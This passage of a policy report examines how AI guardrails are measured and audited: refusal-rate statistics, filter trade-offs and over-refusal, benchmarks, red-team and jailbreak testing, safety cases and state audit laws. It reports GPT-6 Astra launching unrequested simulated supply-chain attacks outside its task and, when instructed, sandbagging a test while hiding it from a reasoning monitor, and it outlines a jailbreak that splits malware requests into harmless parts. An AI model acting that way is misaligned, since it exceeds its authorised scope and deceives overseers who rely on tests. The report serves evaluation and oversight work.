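Suppose a model would refuse 93% of all the forbidden questions that the first bank is meant to represent, and so ought to fail. The tester uses only 300 questions, and a model passes if it fails to refuse no more than 15 of them. This model would miss 21 on average, but the number varies from one sample to the next, and about one time in ten it would miss 15 or fewer and pass. A model that refuses 96% would miss 12 on average, but about one time in seven it would miss 16 or more and fail.

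The second column below gives the chance of passing at several true refusal rates. The third gives that chance if the regulator allowed only 8 misses. Both come from the binomial distribution, which applies when each question has the same chance of producing a miss, regardless of the results on the others.

| True refusal rate | Passes with up to 15 misses in 300 | Passes with up to 8 misses in 300 |
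|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 57% | 3% |
| 96% | 85% | 15% |
| 98% | Over 99% | 85% |

A regulator that allows 15 misses will pass some models whose true refusal rate is below 95%. A regulator that allows only 8 will rarely pass such models, but it will fail most models with a true rate of 96%, and a developer will need a true rate of about 98% to be fairly confident of passing. A statute that sets a pass mark should therefore also state the sample size and the number of misses allowed, because "at least 95%" could mean either limit.

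A bigger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. With 3,000 questions and 150 misses allowed, the 93% model would almost never pass, and the 96% model would fail about three times in a thousand. Checking ten times as many answers would be a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model, but not for the tenants' service.

Even a perfect score on 300 forbidden questions leaves some doubt. A model that misses 1% of such questions would still refuse all 300 about one time in twenty, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. A regulator who sees no misses can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions with no misses. The draft rule for biological weapons allowed five useful answers in 1,000, and a system that gave exactly five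 could have a true rate of just over 1%.

The average can also hide a complete failure in one category. Suppose a provider's question bank holds exactly 500 questions, 20 of them about promoting terrorism, and the model answers all 20 and refuses everything else. A sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the 20, so the model would usually score around 96% and would pass about 95% of the time. A drafter who cares about each category has to set a pass mark for each and require enough questions to give a reliable result. Twelve are too few, since a model that fails on 10% of such questions would still have a better than one in four chance of a perfect score.

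These calculations account only for chance in which questions are drawn. The table treats the 300 questions as a random sample of everything users might ask, but the Chinese tester draws them from a bank that may contain only 500. If the model would miss 35 of those 500, which is again 7%, it passes only about one time in forty, because the sample includes most of the bank. The result is then a good estimate for the bank but possibly a poor one for other questions. A provider could reach 300 questions by writing ten versions of each of 30, but they would reveal little more than the original 30. Neither test procedure limits how many samples a provider may draw before reporting one.

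### When harmful requests are rare

The two refusal banks may be the same size, but in ordinary use harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 100 of a million requests to a chatbot are harmful, and that a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

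This affects what a provider can reasonably do after a filter flags something. Blocking one answer is a modest inconvenience if the user can rephrase the question. If the provider closed the account after every flag, nearly everyone who lost an account would have done nothing wrong. TC260 required measures such as suspension when a user entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. Waiting for repeats removes many accidental flags, but some innocent users can still be flagged repeatedly. For example, a nurse who asks about overdoses will probably do so several times in a shift.

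The provider can move the filter's threshold, and rarity makes each further gain more expensive. These three settings are invented, for the same million requests:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful stopped | Harmless stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | About 1,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 95 | About 10,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 99 | About 50,000 |

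Going from lenient to middle stops 15 more harmful requests and 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 600 harmless requests for each harmful one. Going from middle to strict stops only four more harmful requests, and about 10,000 more harmless ones for each. That might be worthwhile if the four requests would help someone make a biological weapon, but it clearly wouldn't be if they asked for insulting limericks. A single percentage for all harms can't distinguish between these cases, so a drafter should set the two rates separately for each serious harm.

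Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 contains a real case of the same trade-off. Anthropic tested the model through the programming interface without a system prompt, and in its own chatbot, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The model gave harmful answers to 3.66% of harmful requests through the interface and 1.46% in the chatbot. It refused 0.09% of benign requests through the interface and 0.47% in the chatbot. Out of 10,000 requests of each kind, the chatbot would give 220 fewer harmful answers and make 38 more mistaken refusals. The system prompt is probably responsible for most of the difference, but the chatbot also always lets Opus 5 reason before it answers, while some of the interface tests did not.

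This choice would be easy if harmful and benign requests were equally common. But if only 100 requests in a million were harmful, the same rates would mean about two fewer misses and 3,800 more mistaken refusals. The true number of mistaken refusals would be lower, because Anthropic's benign test requests all touch on sensitive subjects, while most ordinary requests are for things like help with a spreadsheet or a recipe. The Chinese 5% mark likewise doesn't predict how often a service refuses its customers.

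A drafter can avoid this confusion by measuring the two errors on different material. A random sample of real traffic is suitable for measuring over-blocking, since nearly all of it is harmless. But if 100 requests in a million are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one on average, so the tester has to write or collect harmful requests to measure misses. The tenants' service could use one random sample for both errors only because tenants often ask for forbidden legal advice.

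A second check can correct many of the mistaken flags, which is another reason for OpenAI to use two tiers of filter. Suppose a slower filter with the same error rates re-examines the roughly 10,000 requests that the first one flagged. It would flag 90 of the 95 harmful requests again, but only about 100 of the harmless ones. These numbers are too optimistic because they assume that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, whereas a harmless message that resembles a dangerous one will often trigger both.

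### Why published refusal rates cannot be compared

Regulators can't usefully rank companies by developers' own published figures, or turn the best figure into a pass mark. The 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra show why.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Clearly harmful single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Conversations modelled on difficult real ones, chosen because existing models did not yet handle them well |
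| What counts as a success | The response does not help with the requested harm | OpenAI's policies do not forbid the response or the model's actions |
| Settings | Filters off; results with and without a system prompt | System-level safeguards off |
| Mistaken refusals | Percentage of benign requests on sensitive subjects refused | Chart of safe handling against helpfulness on legitimate requests |

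The difference in prompts alone makes it useless to compare OpenAI's score with Anthropic's. OpenAI found its older tests too easy to separate good models from better ones, so it built harder tests. It warns that the error rates do not represent average use. OpenAI could therefore report a lower score than Anthropic for a safer model. A regulator who demanded 97% on "the developer's own safety test" would reward whichever company wrote the easiest test.

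Each company also grades against its own policy, and those policies permit different things. Neither company grades on refusals alone. Anthropic notes that Opus 5 often answers extremist claims with relevant law or research instead of refusing, and Anthropic's test can count such an answer as harmless. A Chinese tester counting refusals might mark the same answer as a failure.

Even two models from the same company can change rank depending on where they are tested. Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower harmless response rate than Claude Opus 4.8 through the programming interface (96.65% against 97.46%) but a higher one in the chatbot (99.20% against 98.79%). Someone choosing the safer model would therefore need to know which product people will use. Neither pair of figures includes the effect of the filters that run in the real service.

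An overall average also depends on which categories it includes. According to *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 97.84% on harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from a newly added category, illegal and controlled substances, in which Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time.

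Comparing one developer's cards over time is not much more reliable. Anthropic says its results for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates the tests. OpenAI gives a similar warning and adds that the older models may have changed since their release. To see whether a new model improved, it is better to compare the figures for both models in the newer card. The narrow margins beside Anthropic's percentages, such as plus or minus 0.16 points, do not account for any of these differences.

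### AILuminate as a common test

A fair comparison requires one tester to put the same unpublished questions to every system and grade all the answers the same way. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tries to do this with a benchmark called AILuminate. It covers twelve kinds of hazard: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice, such as legal or medical.

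MLCommons wrote more than 24,000 prompts in each language. Half are public so that developers can practise, and the private half makes up the official test. MLCommons tuned several models to judge safety and uses them to classify which responses violate its written standard. Version 1.1 added French alongside English in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025), and MLCommons has been working on Chinese and Hindi.

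MLCommons gives each system one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", overall and for each hazard. The grades depend on the share of responses that violate the standard, but MLCommons generally sets them relative to two reference systems' performance. A buyer can easily see which of two products did better. A legislator who required "Good" would be setting a pass mark relative to those reference systems, and would need to name the benchmark version, or the duty could change when MLCommons chose new ones.

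With 12,000 private prompts, sampling error is small. If a system gives violating responses 1% of the time, its measured rate will usually be within 0.2 points of that. The automatic grading is a more serious worry, and MLCommons acknowledges that it adds noise. When violations are rare, false ones can outnumber them. Suppose a system truly violates the standard in 60 of 12,000 responses, or 0.5%, and the graders catch all 60 but wrongly mark 1% of the safe responses as violations. That would add about 119 false violations and raise the measured rate to 1.5%, three times the true rate. Human graders would be slower and would disagree with one another about borderline answers.

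The grade also doesn't measure over-blocking, so a regulator that adopted AILuminate would have to add a test of harmless questions, like the second Chinese question bank. It might also want to replace some of the people who write the standard, because the working group includes experts from Google and Microsoft, which sell AI systems. These experts have knowledge that few regulators have, and academics and civil society groups also take part, but a company should not help set the legal minimum for its own product.

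According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 tests only one message and one response at a time, and only for hazards in the content of the answer. It would not detect a chatbot that starts giving unsafe answers after twenty messages, or an agent that deletes a customer's files while writing a harmless reply. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes separate MLCommons projects on agents and on images. MLCommons has also released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks.

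Several of the most advanced models have received "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate safety benchmark under ordinary conditions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreak prompts.

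## Testing against deliberate misuse and judging the remaining risk

Testers usually ask the system each forbidden question in a question bank once, but an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Suppose a system wrongly helps with 1% of harmful requests. The chance that it refuses 100 tries in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer cuts the 1% rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries for the same chance of success, and a simple program can send those in an afternoon.

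The calculation assumes that tries are independent, but real ones rarely are. Someone who repeats the same sentence will mostly get the same refusal, while someone who studies each refusal may do better with each try. An attack that works once also tends to work again. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a system to answer most of the harmful questions in some field. The person who finds it, and anyone they share it with, can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. The average refusal rate might still be 99.9% the day after someone finds such a method, the same as the day before, because hardly anyone is using it yet.

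Testers concerned with deliberate misuse therefore try to measure how much effort an attacker needs. In one OpenAI test of this kind, automated attackers talked to Astra over several turns and adjusted to its replies. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the n attempts the attackers were allowed. The pass rate falls or stays level as n grows, so it means little unless the developer also publishes n.

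### How to read a red-team result

In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system do what it should not. A finding of "no serious bypass" could come from three interns working for an afternoon or from fifty specialists working for a year with a large prize on offer, so a reader needs to know who attacked, what access they had, how long they spent and what counted as success.

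*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could set up such a test. The developer would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and open a bounty programme to the public. It would pay members of the public only when they succeed, while contractors would get a wage plus a bonus for results. It would drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. No tester should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder could benefit from a failed attack, which helps the product reach the market.

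The testers get at least as much access as a real attacker would have. They can send any input, attempt the harmful requests in any order, search the internet and spend some money. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, the testers see it too, because attackers will be able to read it after launch.

Each tester's result is a curve showing how many harmful requests they got answered after a given number of hours. A tester who keeps losing accounts to bans has less time to look for weaknesses, so Clymer and colleagues would let testers keep their accounts but add to their recorded hours the time a banned user would need to get a new one. A second team measures that time.

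Grading matters because an attack can get past a model's refusal and still produce a useless answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. A grader who counted every answer as a success would miss this drop in quality. Clymer and colleagues instead score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as useful as the answer from a version without safeguards.

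Testers' knowledge can also distort the score. A tester who knows the correct answer can see where the model went wrong and steer it back, which a novice could not do, so the result overstates what a novice could get from the model. Clymer and colleagues accept some overstatement because they want the test to err towards overestimating risk.

### Expert hours as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* place this kind of test within a longer procedure. The Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, and it recommends five steps to developers:

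1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, using outsiders to collect it or to assess it.
4. Plan when to test again.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

For the first step, the Institute suggests turning a line from a usage policy, such as "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks", into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. If a user carries out such an attack with the model's help, the user has broken the policy and the developer's safeguards have failed the requirement. The fifth step leaves open how much evidence is enough.

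The UK AI Security Institute has its own testers pose as attackers. The main measure in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new method.

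The improvement of about 40 times is real, but the expert still got through, and the Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The comparison also comes from the most heavily defended subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the Institute, put the time needed to get through at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A company that published only the biological figure would make its product look much safer than it is.

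More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The Institute concludes that the variation comes mostly from how much work a company puts into its defences, so a regulator can't assume that next year's more capable model will be harder to attack.

Expert hours are an awkward unit for a legal requirement because they depend on which expert did the work. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or beyond a novice's understanding. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the number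 of hours a person would need may stop mattering much.

Resistance to misuse can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models. The estimates differ by more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000.

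This result is useful to a buyer, but it covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little expertise and less than $30,000 to spend, so even a novice might be able to afford a $14,000 attack.

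### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed series of such tests on its constitutional classifiers. These filters are trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions, but the prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical.

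Anthropic then built a version that was practical to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's own chatbot, or about 19 extra refusals, and added 23.7% to the computing needed. Anthropic tested this version on automated attacks. The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the earlier version, so neither version had both that testing and the low rate of over-blocking.

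Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, later had people attack that generation of classifiers and two newer designs. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as good as an unguarded model's on the graders' checklist.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 queries | Filtering cost (first design = 100) |
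|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | About 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for whatever it flags | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | About 28 |

The researchers first set the filters in the first two designs to block the same share (0.1%) of a collection of ordinary conversations. Otherwise, the second design might have looked safer only because it blocked more of everything.

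However, the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally weak, the second would still appear at least this much better by chance about one time in four. The third design faced different questions and a different bounty scheme, so its identical rate is only loosely comparable.

The newest version needs about one-fortieth of the computing that the second design in the table used. Its first stage adds almost no computing because, much like OpenAI's activation classifiers, it uses numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer. If the first design still added 23.7% to the model's own computing, the newest adds roughly 1%. When Anthropic ran it on real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or one in 2,000.

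People attacked the newest version for more than 1,700 hours, but no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. This is good evidence that the version can withstand attackers like the bounty hunters. The bounty programme produced the same result for the third design in the table, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. A regulator who saw only the bounty results would have overestimated that design's strength.

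### A test with the filters off

On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build into their own products. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned task. The test ran with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

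Someone who had read only OpenAI's results would have expected the opposite ranking:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went after decoy targets during a hard hacking exercise | 56% of runs | 0% |
| OpenAI: more serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Institute: completed an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% |

The figures don't contradict one another, because the models had different tasks and different opportunities to misbehave. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, accepts that Astra behaved better in OpenAI's settings but denies that this shows it behaves reliably in every environment. OpenAI added a similar caution to its system card six days after publishing it. A requirement that the model "shall not act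 outside its authorised scope in testing" would let the provider choose a test that its model passes.

The UK AI Security Institute had a good reason to switch the filters off. It explained, when describing other tests from July 2026, that as a trusted partner it can disable filters to find out what a model can do, and that the test conditions then differ from what the public gets. The 29.2% figure therefore does not estimate how often a paying customer would see an attack. It also does not measure how easily a criminal could misuse Astra, because no one in the simulation was trying to misuse it.

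The result with the filters off indicates how much OpenAI relies on its other protections. If Astra rarely attacked anyone with the filters off, a broken filter would matter less. A regulator should therefore ask for results both with the filters off and in the configuration that customers use, and should not accept either as a substitute for the other.

### From a test result to a risk estimate

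Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to get past a product's safeguards. Whether 40 hours is enough depends on who is likely to attack, how patient they are and how much the product would help them. A safety case can connect the test to these questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British military standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

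The simplest safety case for an AI model argues that the model is not capable of the harm in question. Clymer and colleagues write a safety case for a model that is capable of it, so their argument has to rest on the model's safeguards. They argue that the product adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm, which they call the threshold. They connect the red team's hours to that claim in the following steps.

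Experts estimate how many novices each year will make a serious attempt (more than two weeks of work) to cause the harm, and how long each will continue before giving up.

To judge how much the product adds to the chance of harm, experts estimate how likely a person is to succeed in causing harm without the product and with an unguarded version of it. They make both estimates for each length of time the person might spend trying, and they use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to inform the second.

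**Effort to bypass.** The red team's curves show how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and would get Q answers a month from an unguarded model. He would then take r/Q months without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) months with them, where E(r) is the time he spends getting round them. Clymer and colleagues assume that he ends up with the same chance of success either way, only later:

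p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The safeguards reduce risk because some attackers give up during the extra time.

The expected harm per year is the number of attempts a year, multiplied by the average chance of success and the damage from each success. The product's contribution is this figure minus the expected harm per year in a world without the product.

Bans slow attackers down. Developers also have to keep testing after release, because outsiders will find new attacks. In Clymer and colleagues' account, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within one month of a warning.

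### One run with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The harm is an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers and costs $10 million. Each year 100 novices attempt it, spending an average of three months each, or 300 months in total. For simplicity, the chance of success rises steadily with effort.

- Without the product, each month of effort gives a 0.1% chance of success. Over 300 months that is 0.3 successful attacks a year.
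- With an unguarded product, each month gives 1%, or 3 successful attacks a year.
- With safeguards, each month of progress costs one more month to get past the filters and another to replace banned accounts. Three months of effort now achieve what one did before, so there is 1 successful attack a year.

The guarded product therefore adds 0.7 attacks a year, or $7 million of expected harm, compared with $27 million for the unguarded one. If the threshold is $10 million, the developer may release the guarded product. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

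| Change | Harm added per year |
|---|---|
| None | $7 million |
| 10 attempts a year | $0.7 million |
| 1,000 attempts a year | $70 million |
| Filters take no time to get past, but bans still work | $12 million |
| Filters and bans both fail | $27 million |
| Each month of progress takes ten months in all | $0 |

The number of attempts affects the estimate most. A tenfold error in that number changes the estimate tenfold, while the failure of every safeguard would raise it less than fourfold. An error in the damage figure would have the same effect as an error in the number of attempts, but a regulator can at least look at what past attacks on hospitals have cost. The red team is the expensive part of the exercise, but it doesn't measure the number of attempts or the damage.

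Its result is still useful because the number of attempts and the damage multiply the guarded and unguarded figures equally, so they cancel out when the two are compared. Whether there are 10 attempts or 1,000, these safeguards remove about three-quarters of the harm that the product would otherwise add. The last row is even more useful to a drafter because once getting past the safeguards takes as much time as the product saves, an attacker gains nothing from using the product, and the number of attackers no longer matters.

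Response time can also determine whether the year's added harm stays under the threshold. Suppose that once a year someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats both the filters and the bans. While it works, the product adds harm at a rate of $27 million a year. If the developer fixes it within a month, the year's total is about $8.7 million, which is still under the threshold. If the fix takes three months, the total is $12 million, which is over the threshold.

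This version is harsher than the original in that it lets the risk jump on the day of publication. Clymer and colleagues simulated an example in which the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers already at work needed time to benefit, so their one-month response was fast enough. They acknowledge that it would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days, and they do not solve that case.

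Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. For example, the model assumes that attempts are independent of one another, that attackers need a fixed number of answers per day, and that the product affects the risk only through the time attackers spend.

The safety case needs the model to behave in tests as it does in use, a premise that looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Part of the evidence for it was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. OpenAI has since told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions,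 so the test does not show that it would do this unprompted. But OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried, so a safety case written today needs better evidence that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

### What "sufficient" means, and who decides

Companies' own frameworks rarely contain a number like the $10 million threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and on 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards did so. The announcement was fairly specific about what the safeguards had to "robustly" prevent, which included criminals using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems. But it set no figure for how often the safeguards could fail, or for how many hours they should hold out against an expert.

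Google DeepMind's paper aims for "tolerably low" misuse risk and the EU code of practice refers to "acceptable" risk, but neither term is precise. Clymer and colleagues give a more definite standard, under which safeguards are sufficient if the guarded model poses no more risk than a less capable, unguarded model whose risk the developer has already accepted. This provides a baseline for comparison, but any mistake in accepting the earlier risk carries over.

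The company almost always decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a group of staff makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The Institute recommends that developers share their reasoning with outsiders for criticism, but its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is voluntary and it has no power to block a release.

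The US government overruled Anthropic in June over the disputed bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. If the two sides had set a threshold beforehand, they would still have disagreed, but they could have argued about whether the bypass took the product over it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues for setting thresholds in advance because a developer can make its release decisions transparent by tying those thresholds to measurements.

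Sceptics can fairly object that the key inputs are guesses. Nobody knows how many people will try to shut down a hospital next year with a chatbot's help. The example safety case uses expert judgement as evidence at seven points, and Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". A developer that wants to release can assume 10 attempts where a pessimist would assume 1,000, and the result will still look like a measurement. Always choosing the pessimistic figure isn't a solution either. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

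The reply is that a developer who releases a product has already made these guesses, even if no one wrote them down. Once they are on paper, an outsider who thinks 1,000 attempts is more realistic can substitute that number, get $70 million and ask the developer to explain the difference. That outsider can do little with the statement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk. The reply succeeds, but only where someone outside the company can see the numbers and has the power to act on them.

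A regulator could also make the least certain estimates itself instead of leaving them to companies. For each serious harm, it could publish one figure for attempts and one for damage, and require every developer to use them. Developers would supply what they can measure, such as how long their safeguards delay an attacker and how quickly they fix a new weakness. No company could then pass by assuming there are fewer criminals than its competitors do. Police and intelligence services are better placed to estimate that number.

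## Having outsiders check guardrails across companies

A regulator that supplied the number of attackers would still depend on each developer's own figures for how long the safeguards delay them. Someone outside the company has to check those figures, and in most industries that is an auditor's job. An auditor needs audit criteria, the written standards for judging what a company does. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) requires these criteria to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete.

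"The provider shall maintain effective guardrails" is hard to check because two competent auditors could examine the same product and disagree about whether it complies. A claim that is easier to check is "on 1 March, the version sold to the public gives useful help with no more than 10 of 1,000 unpublished requests for malware". This claim is relevant to someone worried about malware. It is measurable if two testers with the same requests and grading instructions would get about the same count, and objective if the company had no say in choosing the requests. It is still incomplete because it doesn't limit how often the product refuses harmless requests or what a persistent attacker can get.

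### Whether a guardrail exists, is followed, or works

An auditor can check whether a guardrail exists, whether the company followed its own procedure, or whether the guardrail works. A company can do well on the first two and badly on the last.

Suppose a firm sells a coding assistant. Its written procedure calls for a malware filter, a test of 400 forbidden requests before each release, and a manager's signature if the filter catches at least 95% of them. One auditor checks that the filter exists by opening the live configuration and sending a few test messages, which takes half a day. Another checks the procedure by reading the records for the year's nine releases, and finds a test report and a signature for each, with scores between 96% and 99%.

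Somebody hires two security researchers to attack a firm's AI product for a week. On the second day, one of them asks for a piece of malware in four harmless-looking parts and combines them himself. By Friday, the method has worked for 31 of the 40 kinds of malware on their list. The firm had done everything it promised, but its tests missed this method because all 400 test requests were single messages, and it had used the same 400 for every release.

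The procedure audit was still worth doing, since it would have caught a firm that skipped its tests. But a customer could take "no exceptions found" to mean that the filter stops malware. Many technology companies already buy a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on controls such as those that protect customer data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs this examination with a certification called AIUC-1. The certification adds quarterly technical testing of AI agents, which is at least an attempt to find out whether the controls work.

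### Who checks what under the 2026 rules

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California followed on 9 September with SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors without requiring any AI company to use one. In the EU, the European Commission can inspect general-purpose models itself. Six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House accord, on 29 September.

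| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A competent third party chosen by the developer | An organisation the state has designated | A registered auditor | The Commission, or experts it appoints | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Against what | The Act's duties, including the developer's own framework | Methods the organisation proposes | The relevant state law, using industry standards where they exist | The Act's duties for general-purpose models | Whether controls are "operating as intended" |
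| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Not specified | Not specified, but the report must disclose gaps | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code | Not specified |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the client, at market rates | Usually the client | The Commission | Not specified |
| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for designation | The auditor's registration details | No general duty to publish findings | Nothing required |
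| After a failure | A civil penalty, if the Attorney General sues | The organisation can lose its designation | The auditor can lose its registration | Fines, or restriction or recall of the model | The company is to fix the problem |

### Illinois: an audit against the company's own promises

The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records a House vote of 110 to 0. The Act applies to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and imposes the same central duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework.

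The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. Like SB 53, the Act sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that carefully follows a weak procedure, as the coding firm did, would pass.

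An auditor could still end up checking whether the guardrails work, in two ways. If a developer promises a result in its framework, such as filters that withstand 40 hours of expert attack, the auditor can't confirm compliance without checking that result. The audited duties also include a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if a developer tells the public that its filters stop nearly all help with biological weapons, an auditor has good reason to find out whether they do. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a developer can avoid both kinds of scrutiny by promising few results in its framework and saying little publicly about how well its guardrails work.

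The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a leaked description of what a biological filter looks for would help people evade it. But an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes months later. The Act also gives the auditor no express right to attack the model, although one could argue that "all materials" includes a test copy.

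Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The Attorney General can ask to see the report, but the same redactions apply. Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. However, no clause plainly entitles them to one. Adding a sentence that gives the Attorney General the full report in confidence would fix this.

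An unfavourable report doesn't stop a release and is not itself a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, and can do so if a developer skips the audit, breaks its framework or makes a false statement. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### California: rules for the auditors

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide what qualifies an auditor as an "independent verification organization". The agency must consider the auditor's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The company may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result.

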